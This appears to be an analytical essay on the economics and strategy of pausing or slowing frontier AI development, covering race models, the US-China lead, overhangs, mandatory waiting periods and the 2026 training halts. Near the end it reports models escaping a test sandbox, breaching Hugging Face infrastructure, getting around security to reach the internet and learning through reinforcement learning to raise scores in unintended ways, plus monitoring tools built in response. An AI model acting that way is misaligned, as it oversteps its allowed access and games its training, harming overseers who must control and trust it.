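A ceiling on the monthly hazard can even raise the total risk of catastrophe. Gan simulates a developer that slows down to stay under the ceiling. If research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the developer falls 52 months behind and the risk rises by 20 percentage points, because the hazard is lower each month but lasts much longer. In the same circumstances, a fixed 12-month pause with extra safety research would lower the risk by about 20 points. The ceiling also allows a high total risk, since a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent risk.

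### What customers lose

Under the plan that works at 69 percent productivity, customers get no AI services for 30 months. Gan estimates that they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, and all of the value they would have received in the first two years. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would reduce the losses from keeping the promises. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least as high as the scenario assumes, the developer could limit the period devoted solely to safety research to 7.5 months. Customers would then get 39 percent of the computing power while development caught up with its delayed schedule. They would lose about 4 percent of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value. The risk would again be 8 percent, compared with 2 percent under the stricter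 plan at that level of productivity.

The five-year losses look small because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so it grows about a thousandfold in five years. Services in the later years are therefore worth far more than the ones customers miss at the beginning. If growth slowed, the same pause would cost a larger share of the total. With a 36-month takeoff, the stricter plan costs 43 percent of the five-year value instead of 13 percent.

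### Do longer pauses have rising returns?

Gan's model covers pauses of months and a single kind of catastrophe. Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, have disagreed about pauses lasting years or decades. Pauses that long might also help with other problems, such as how to treat AIs that may be conscious, how to keep AI from concentrating power in a few hands, and how to protect people from manipulation by AI.

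MacAskill supports slowing down, particularly once AI reaches about human level, but thinks the first months are the most valuable. On this view, the value of a slowdown grows no faster than the logarithm of how long the period of explosive AI progress lasts. Stretching that period from six months to a year would then be worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier.

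MacAskill gives several reasons to expect diminishing returns from a longer pause. Research on most problems yields less as it goes on, and there is nothing more to gain once a problem is completely solved. Even a short pause would keep society from being taken by surprise. People can also make progress without a pause, for example by preparing AIs to work on these problems sooner.

Dai doubts that such problems can be solved without a pause of several decades, and worries that AIs may find it easier to persuade human judges than to make real progress. Dai gives three reasons why longer pauses might have rising returns:

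- Humanity may have to solve several problems, and solving all but one may not be enough.
- A long pause would allow time to enhance human intelligence, and each new generation of researchers could work faster than the last.
- Progress in reasoning and coordination may eventually reach a point where humanity makes a good decision about AI, so the last bit of progress before that point would be extremely valuable.

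Dai illustrates the first reason with a formula. If the chance of solving one problem after a pause of $x$ years is

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,1+x/10}}$$

then the chance of solving four such problems is $f(x)^4$, provided that success on one is independent of success on the others. (Dai doesn't specify a unit of time, but years fit the discussion.)

| Length of pause | One problem: chance of success | Gain over the last ten years | Four problems: chance of success | Gain over the last ten years |
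|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | 6.3% | – |
| 10 years | 75.0% | 25.0 points | 31.6% | 25.4 points |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 58.6% | 27.0 points |
| 30 years | 93.8% | 6.3 points | 77.2% | 18.6 points |
| 40 years | 96.9% | 3.1 points | 88.1% | 10.8 points |

If safety depends on solving one problem, each decade of a pause adds half as much safety as the decade before. If four problems must all be solved, the gain rises from the first decade to the second and then falls. The gain is smaller at first because progress on any one problem adds little safety while the others are likely to remain unsolved.

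As in Gan's scenario, whether returns rise or diminish depends on the units. The logarithm of the chance of success, which corresponds to cumulative hazard, has diminishing returns from the start, even with four problems. The chance itself has rising returns only while success is still unlikely. With $N$ independent problems that follow Dai's formula, each extra year adds more to the chance of solving them all than the year before, until the chance of solving each one reaches $(N-1)/N$. For four problems, this threshold is 75 percent, reached after ten years. For ten problems, it is 90 percent, reached after about 23 years.

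So Dai's first reason is sound if there are many separate problems and humanity is not close to solving them. It is much weaker if one advance would solve several of them. If solving any one of the four problems meant solving them all, the chance of solving all four would be $f$ instead of $f^4$, and returns would diminish as MacAskill says. Returns would also diminish from the start if each problem already had a 90 percent chance of being solved.

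The other two reasons add little to the case for a short pause. Enhanced researchers would take decades to grow up, so a pause of a year or two would have the drawbacks of waiting for them without the benefit of their work. Nobody knows when a turning point in reasoning or coordination would come, so its expected value is spread over many years, as with an unknown deadline.

The two views differ less over a one-year pause than over decades. Suppose explosive progress would last six months without a pause. If value grows with the logarithm of time, the second six months of the pause are worth 58 percent as much as the first six. In Dai's example with four problems, they are worth about 6 percent more than the first six.

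## Rivals and the length of a lead

A developer with rivals can't freely choose how long to pause, because a rival may launch first. Fear of that can make the developer launch earlier than it would without rivals, which economists call preemption.

### How a race uses up the value of waiting

Suppose a company can launch an improving technology in any of the next four years. A launch would be worth 0 in year 1, 10 in year 2, 18 in year 3 and 24 in year 4, so a company without rivals would wait until year 4. Suppose instead that a rival could launch the same technology, and whoever comes second gets nothing. If the rival plans to launch in year 4, the company should launch in year 3 and get 18. The rival can anticipate this, so it would move to year 2, and the company would respond by launching in year 1, when a launch is worth nothing.

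Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed such races in 1985. The race stops once coming first is worth no more than coming second. If the second company could still earn 10 by joining later, neither company would need to launch before year 2.

Steven Grenadier (2002) combined competition with real options, so the value of a launch also changes unpredictably. In the earlier threshold example, a lone owner should wait until a project is worth twice its cost. Grenadier found that with enough competitors, companies invest when a project is worth barely more than its cost, so waiting loses almost all its value.

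Competition doesn't always have this effect. According to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Weeds found that rivals may all hold back if a technology is risky enough. In these models, a company whose launch fails loses only what it invested, and a company that waited is unharmed. Tan asks what happens when a failed launch harms everyone.

### When both sides bear the catastrophe

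In Tan's model, two sides race to launch artificial general intelligence. A launch costs $I$ and is safe with probability $\pi$. A safe launch creates a prize $V$, of which the second side gets a share $S$. An unsafe launch costs each side $D$, whoever caused it. Coming first is worth $L$ and coming second is worth $F$:

$$L = (1-S)\,\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$F = S\,\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The expected catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Coming first is better whenever

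$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi}$$

and $D$ does not appear.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A launch costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the side that launches second gets nothing.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each side | Prize above which first beats second | Prize above which the launcher expects a gain | Prize above which both sides together expect a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
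| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 2,000 | 12.5 | 512.5 | 1,012.5 |

If the prize is 50 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, the launcher can expect to lose 10. But the side that comes second can expect to lose 40, so a side that thinks its rival is about to launch should launch first. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region, because it raises the prize needed for an expected gain without changing the prize that starts a race.

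Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike survives, so a more destructive war raises the prize needed to justify striking first. With the same numbers, that prize would be 62.5.

The race gets worse if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a company puts its own chance of a safe launch at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, launching first has an extra value of $0.1 \times 200 = 20$, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This is more than the cost of launching, so the company would launch first even if the technology were worth nothing. If each side thought the other was more careful, the same term would be negative and would give both a reason to wait.

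### Where the cancellation fails

Tan compares coming first with coming second, but a third possible outcome is that neither side launches. If the prize is worth 50 and a catastrophe means a loss of 200, this third outcome is worth 0 to each side, which is better than the expected loss of 10 from launching. A side that trusts its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly concluded in a 2025 study for the RAND Corporation that mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their study describes the choice before a race starts, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate.

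This reply has some merit. If both sides expect the prize to grow to 62.5, the point at which launching would be worthwhile even without a rival, each will want to launch just before the other, which pushes the launch earlier and earlier, as in the four-year example. But if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 2,000, this happens only if they expect the prize to reach 512.5. So a larger catastrophe does make restraint easier to sustain, unless one side is already convinced that the other is about to launch.

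The catastrophe terms also cancel only if both sides would launch at the same time. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe launch rises with time, as researchers learn more. If the rival needs another six months, the chance of a safe launch might rise from 80 to 85 percent by then. With a prize of 50 and a loss of 200 from a catastrophe, launching today is worth −10, and launching just before the rival is ready is worth 2.5. With a loss of 2,000, waiting improves the result by about 100 instead of 12.5, so the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal to a side with a lead.

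The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful. Chang Che argues in The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I. “Race”* that the first to innovate rarely wins. If the second side got a quarter of the prize, the threshold for racing would double from 12.5 to 25, and with an equal split there would be no reason to race. Past industries are imperfect evidence, though, because no early car maker could use its cars to stop others from making them, whereas Tan expects general AI to allow that kind of dominance.

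### Changing the payoffs

Tan's remedies are meant to make launching first less attractive. One is a penalty only for the side that launches: a developer would deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if it launched without an independent safety certificate. Tan sets the penalty at $2D$, or 400 in the example, because each of the two sides would lose 200 in a catastrophe. But Tan calculates this as if the developer paid only when a launch went wrong. Under the rule Tan describes, any uncertified launch would forfeit the deposit, so 80, the expected loss to both sides together, would be enough. Tan acknowledges that nobody could cover the cost of global ruin and recommends the scheme mainly for disasters that people would survive. The scheme also needs an authority that can make the developer pay, which is hard to imagine if the developer is a superpower.

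Sharing the prize would instead make losing the race less bad. In the example, guaranteeing the second side a 44 percent share would prevent any launch that leaves the two sides worse off together. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 2,000, the share would have to be 49 percent. But the winner would have to keep this promise after gaining the dominance that makes the race so intense.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund, financed from the race's surplus, to speed up safety research. In its example, the launcher would break even on a prize of 50 if the chance of a safe launch rose from 80 to 84 percent, but the two sides together would break even only at about 91 percent.

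Tan expects reliable inspections to calm a race at first. A leader that knows its rival is far behind can ignore the threat and concentrate on safety. But near the end, the side in second place could learn from inspections that it is about to lose, and it might launch an unsafe system in response. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

According to Tan, a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. This prediction depends on the cancellation, so it is weaker when one side has a lead or when both could still hold back. A disaster that frightened both governments might also give each more reason to trust the other to wait.

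### A pause just shorter than the lead

In 2023, Scott Alexander described a way to use a lead, the "surgical pause", in Astral Codex Ten. If the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the right length for a pause seems to be 1.9999 years. The pause would come just before the dangerous system is built, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. Alexander also raised the objection that nobody may know how long the lead is or when the dangerous system is near. Gan's result that a late pause can add danger makes it more serious to misjudge when the system is near.

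Suppose a leader thinks its lead is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 12 months, and that it would lose 80 if a rival overtook it. The table shows the expected cost of a pause.

| Length of pause | Chance that the rival has overtaken | Expected cost of the last month | Chance that the rival overtakes in the next month, if it hasn't yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 25% | 10 | 16.7% |
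| 8 months | 50% | 10 | 25% |
| 10 months | 75% | 10 | 50% |
| 12 months | 100% | 10 | – |
| 13 months | 100% | 0 | – |

If the lead is equally likely to be any length from four to twelve months, the first four months of a pause add no expected loss. Each of the next eight adds an eighth of the loss from losing the race, and later months add nothing because the lead is already gone. The expected loss added by each month therefore rises and then falls, so the total is neither convex nor concave over the full range of pause lengths. A leader that paused for eight months, the average lead, would lose the race half the time.

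If a leader is already pausing and can see that its rival hasn't caught up, its risk of being overtaken in the next month rises from 12.5 percent after four months to 50 percent after ten. When the leader is first planning the pause, though, the later months add no more risk than the earlier ones, because the rival may well have overtaken it before they come.

Once a rival has overtaken the leader, the rival's models determine how fast the danger grows, so a pause by the leader alone adds little safety. The leader therefore has no reason to keep pausing alone after the twelfth month just because doing so adds no further cost. Suppose each month of pause brings a benefit of 15 until the rival overtakes. The best pause then lasts about 6.7 months, with a one in three chance of losing the lead, and is worth about 67. If the benefit is less than 10 a month, the leader should stop after four months.

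Better information about the rival would be valuable, because a leader that knew the length of its lead could always resume just in time. It would pause for eight months on average and never lose, which is worth 120 instead of 67.

A leader may not be able to stop and restart so precisely. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of her argument, Nora Belrose warned that political pressure to end a pause would grow as other countries caught up. Developers might then resume suddenly instead of gradually.

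Alexander returned to the idea in 2026 with a "Plan C" for companies that take safety seriously. They would build powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible, use the lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is equivalent to openly racing to win. (SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is a strategy Alexander opposes.) Tan's saviour premium supports the objection. If two companies both follow Plan C and each considers the other reckless, each will try to launch just before the other does, and the time for safety work will shrink towards zero.

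Alexander would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments to Plan C or, failing that, a pause agreed among the companies most concerned about safety, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026).

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company could pause first and resume if the others did not follow. In the example above, a three-month pause would not risk losing the lead, but it would leave less of it for later. Pausing first might also change what rivals expect, and in Tan's race each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Irving doubts that getting a company to promise to pause if others do would be easier than getting it to pause, because companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

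### How long is the American lead?

One measure of the American lead over China is the gap between their public models. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) compared the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had passed that level six months earlier, on 23 April. Abu Baker concludes that the United States could slow down for a month without risking its lead.

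Lifland and colleagues estimate that American developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese developers, who would take about a year to catch up if the Americans halted. The lead measures how long ago the Americans were where the Chinese are now, but the catch-up time is what matters for a pause. Together, the estimates imply that the Chinese would take one and a half to three times as long as the Americans did to make the same progress.

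tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make the same distinction. They separate the capabilities that Chinese developers produce with their own chips, people and data from those that they derive from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

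If copying matters that much, slowing the leader also slows its followers. Lifland and colleagues argue that under a domestic slowdown, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal. This argument is stronger against Chinese companies overtaking American ones than against their catching up. If American companies stop training but keep selling access to their existing models, Chinese companies can get close to the American level by copying those models, but they would have to get past it on their own.

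The follower's pace also determines whether stopping or slowing down is better. Suppose American developers are six months of progress ahead of China. In the table, the delay is how far they have fallen behind their own full-speed schedule when China catches up.

| American pace | China at full American pace: catches up after | Delay gained | China at half that pace: catches up after | Delay gained |
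|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| A quarter of full pace | 8 months | 6 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| Half of full pace | 12 months | 6 months | Never | Keeps growing |

If China can match the full American pace, the lead allows the Americans six months of delay, whether they stop or slow down. If China can manage only half that pace, the Americans can delay longer by slowing down than by stopping, and at half speed they would never lose their lead.

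*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a reason to expect something like the second case. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, provided that the Chinese company couldn't copy. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run many more of them. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses as China.

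Parrack's argument could fail if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls on chips broke down. Parrack also warns that a lead isn't real if China can steal the best models overnight. But that also weakens the case against a pause, because a pause wouldn't sacrifice a lead that theft would erase anyway, and the time could be used to improve security.

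### Is a domestic slowdown enough?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated slowing could provide this time without the United States losing its lead. A year or two is longer than the current US lead over China, so this would require either a longer lead or slower progress in China. In May 2026, Anthropic had suggested that action on export controls and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

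By November, Amodei was writing that the right choices could make the risks "very small". His essay still rejects a pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. It supports both coordination with China and export controls, but most of its proposals are for American law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei also argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to slow China down.

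Lifland reads this as implying that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small, though Amodei doesn't say so outright. Lifland disagrees, because that would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is "nowhere near that long". Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers should resume, but go as slowly as they could without losing.

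Much of this disagreement is about how fast safety research works. Tan's model gives the chance of a safe launch after $\tau$ years of research as $1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\lambda$ is the speed of learning. If one year is enough to reach 95 percent, a one-year lead might suffice. If it takes ten years, the chance after one year is only 26 percent. No plausible lead would last ten years, so other countries would have to slow down too.

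The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what such an agreement might look like. Countries would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The United States would deliberately give up most of its lead. In Tan's terms, this would reduce the incentive to race by raising the share of the prize that goes to those who don't come first. It would also leave many more developers close behind if the agreement collapsed.

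### Talks between the United States and China

The U.S. and Chinese governments held talks on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed later that month on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a further agreement on a channel for AI incidents.

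Trump and President Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). None of these reported agreements limits the training of new models. An incident channel could help each side learn about accidents, but it would not show how close the other was to launching, which is what a leader unsure of its lead most needs to know.

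The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Such restrictions may lengthen the American lead, and so the time the United States could pause alone without falling behind, but they may also make an agreement harder to reach. In September, Chinese experts described both sides of the American debate about slowing AI as attempts to contain China, according to Sputnik International's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying China's state-run Global Times, so the report is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks privately. But a government that did see a slowdown as containment would have little reason to join one while it was behind.

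## What a training halt stops, what it costs and how much time it gains

A six-month halt on training does not necessarily delay later AI models by six months. Chips, algorithms, data and money can keep building up during the halt. The faster developers can turn this overhang into better models, the less time the halt gains.

### What keeps growing during a halt

Computing power is the easiest input to project. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI research with computing power growing by about 180 percent a year. At that rate, a developer would have about 13 percent more after a six-week halt and two thirds more after six months. A short halt would hardly change this growth, because factories already struggle to make enough chips.

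Money can also keep coming in. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic raised \$81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November 2026, eleven days before it announced its training delay. But investors pay for chips because they expect better models, so a halt that looked permanent would probably slow the growth of computing power too.

Whether algorithms and data keep improving during a halt depends on what it covers. If it stops all research on making models more capable, algorithms stop improving. If it stops only training runs above a certain size, researchers can still test new algorithms on smaller models, and companies can keep collecting user data and writing practice tasks for the next model.

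During a halt, nobody trains stronger models, so the help those models would have given researchers can't build up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did in the past and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI. Researchers would keep the tools that produced this acceleration during a halt, but the tools would improve more slowly or not at all.

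### Does a pause end in a burst?

In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire. In her view, researchers learn how to make AI safe by working with increasingly capable models, so their time with advanced models matters more than the total time before dangerous ones arrive. A pause gives them longer with today's models, but when it ends, the overhang lets developers rush through the next few levels of capability, leaving less time to study each one.

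Suppose developers normally make one month of progress per month. They halt for six months, then work at double speed until they have recovered half of the lost progress. This takes three months, during which they make six months of progress. They then return to normal speed and stay three months behind their original schedule.

| Model due without the halt | Arrives with the halt | Delay |
|---|---|---|
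| Month 1 | Month 6.5 | 5.5 months |
| Month 3 | Month 7.5 | 4.5 months |
| Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |

The first models after the halt are almost six months late, but later ones are only three months late. If the burst lasted six months, any model due after the first year would arrive on time.

In this example, the halt gives researchers six more months with today's models but three fewer months with the next ones. If a month with today's models is worth a fraction $q$ of a month with the next ones, the halt helps safety research only if $6q > 3$, or $q > 1/2$. In general, $q$ has to exceed the fraction of lost progress that developers recover. Someone can therefore agree with Belrose that researchers learn more from advanced models and still favour a pause, if they expect developers to recover only a little of that progress.

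Governments could avoid a burst of progress at the end of a pause by capping the size of training runs and keeping the cap in place. Models could still improve slowly through better methods and more computing power for each answer. They might eventually reach human level under the cap, so there would be no later date on which developers could suddenly use all their chips. The cap would slow dangerous capabilities but not prevent them. Governments could also raise the cap in small steps, though they would have to resist pressure to lift it all at once.

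A burst of progress after a pause also has practical limits. A much larger training run needs many more chips working together and can take months, and each further increase in size may bring a smaller improvement. Some acceleration would happen even without a pause, as AI takes over more of the research, so comparing the burst with today's pace exaggerates the harm done by the pause.

### When only the largest runs stop

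Suppose better methods and more computing power each account for half of normal progress. If a six-month halt stops all research but chip production continues, developers end it with six months' worth of extra chips and no new methods. They can then quickly recover about half of the lost progress, as in the example above. If the halt stops only the largest runs, developers also have the new methods, and their first run after the halt can aim for almost the same level as it would have without one. They can't immediately recover the time that a run takes or the lessons they would have learned from the models they didn't train.

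In an extreme case, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that is right, the company recovers about 94 percent of the lost time. Such a halt may also increase the number of competitors, because it gives smaller companies time to learn what the leaders already know.

### Making new models wait before they do research

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is a shorter version of a rule that Amodei wants made law. The legal minimum would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates AI speeding up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

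The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model in turn. But it is much shorter than all the waits added together, because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose building a new model takes 120 days at the present speed of research, and each new model doubles that speed once researchers can use it. If they can use each model immediately, the second takes 60 days to build, the third 30, and the fifth about a week. The table shows how late each model arrives if researchers have to wait before using it.

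| New model | Due without a wait | Delay with a 14-day wait | Delay with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 120 | None | None |
| Second | Day 180 | 7 days | 30 days |
| Third | Day 210 | 14 days | 60 days |
| Fourth | Day 225 | 21 days | 75 days |
| Fifth | Day 232.5 | 28 days | 97.5 days |

The first model arrives on time because researchers build it with the tools they already have. If a new model multiplies the speed of research by $s$, being unable to use it for $W$ days loses

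$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of work, provided that building the next model takes longer than the wait. With a doubling of speed, a 14-day wait loses seven days per model. If each new model made research only 20 percent faster, the loss would be just over two days. If researchers stopped work completely during each 60-day wait, the fifth model would be 240 days late instead of 97.5.

Each day of waiting delays the fifth model by 2 days under the 14-day rule but by only 1.6 days under the 60-day rule, because long waits start to overlap. A day spent two models behind loses three quarters of a day's work, less than the full day's work lost over two separate days spent one model behind. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting also gains less time under the longer rule, about 2.1 days compared with 2.6 under the shorter one.

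Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Between their two results, each added day of waiting gains about 1.9 days. At that rate, gaining a year would take a wait of about six months, and probably longer because the gain per day seems to shrink. The mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, will follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Even if each wait gained the full 14 days, the total gain would be only 84 days.

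These forecasts depend on the takeoff model. Lifland, who works on it, projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the white-collar milestone by about four weeks. These figures are close to Gould and Bostock's, but the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because both sets come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland's projection for the longer wait also assumes, generously, that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

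The speed of the takeoff is a large source of uncertainty. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's present pace were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times its historical pace. In ronbodkin's variant of the model, AI gets better only slowly at judging whether research results will hold up in real use, and it outperforms top experts at nearly everything by February 2029. If this judgment improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moves up to June 2027. If it improves more slowly, each new model speeds up research less, so each wait probably gains less time, but there would also be less need to wait.

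### When the clock starts

A developer can more easily evade a waiting period if it decides when a new model exists. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (writing as annawang, 2026) proposes starting the waiting period when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the model's exact weights. For the next 10 days, the company could use that version only for safety testing. Legislators could later raise the minimum to as many as 90 days, because some failures, such as those involving long tasks or groups of AIs, take longer to find.

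Wang would let the company continue training the same model during the wait. Blocking this would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and cause improved algorithms to build up into an overhang. The rule would apply once a version was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. An auditor could allow an exception in an emergency, such as when a developer needed a new model to stop an older one that was causing harm.

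Other proposals would let developers use a model in their own research only after its public release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a model to be in public use for 90 days before developers could use it to help build its successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would restrict developers to publicly released models for all internal research. Either rule would let outsiders see what the company's researchers were using and let the company earn money during the wait. But either rule would give a company a reason to release a dangerous model early.

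*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, customers go without the model while the developer uses it to speed up research on the next one.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a waiting period with a cap on the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable. They find the cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period has little effect at first and more once each new model greatly speeds up research. In the example above, the first model arrived on time even with a 60-day wait.

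### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into outside systems or took other unauthorized actions. OpenAI acted after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that several of its models had breached the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test.

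OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs continued. Heath reports that it also moved resources to safety work. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) also describes a slowdown in new model releases. By early September, OpenAI had added monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If the teams can't resolve an alert in that time, the tools pause the activity.

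Anthropic's first halt paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. It followed two incidents, reported in late July, in which the company's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. One incident occurred during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Nolan, Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to raise its score in ways its developers did not intend. That was a reason to halt reinforcement learning in particular, since more of it might have strengthened the behaviour.

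According to Lotz, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting that month. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

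On the same day, Anthropic announced its six-week delay, which moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei gives two main reasons for the delay: to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He says that no safety or security incident prompted it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

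Outsiders can't easily tell how much a delay like this slows a company down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to post-training, the later stages that make a model useful. If so, the pause would be part of the normal cycle. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were fake. Independent evaluators inside the company could give better evidence if they were allowed to see how it used its chips. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

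The value of a halt also depends on how well the companies use the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's halts but told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Without them, a halt can end with the next model no safer than before.

### What a month costs the developer

Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Estimating the cost of a halt requires assumptions about chips, financing and postponed revenue.

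A developer pays for its chips whether or not it uses them, but chips freed by a training halt rarely have to sit idle for long. In September, according to Siddiqui, demand for OpenAI's new Astra model left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its \$200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Every 100,000 people turned away would have paid \$20 million a month. Chips freed by a halt could have served some of them once engineers had prepared the machines.

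Financing costs depend on how much money the halt ties up. Suppose investors require a return of 10 percent a year and cash in the bank earns 4 percent. If Anthropic left all \$81 billion of its share-sale proceeds in the bank, the six-point difference would cost about \$405 million a month. But a company that delays one training run can still spend on offices, staff, customer services and other research. If the delay tied up a tenth of the money, it would cost about \$40 million a month.

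Postponed revenue is probably the largest cost of a long halt. In a growing market, each extra month that a better model is delayed loses the company more profit than the month before. The company can earn back more of this later if the delayed model also stays on sale for longer, which depends partly on rivals.

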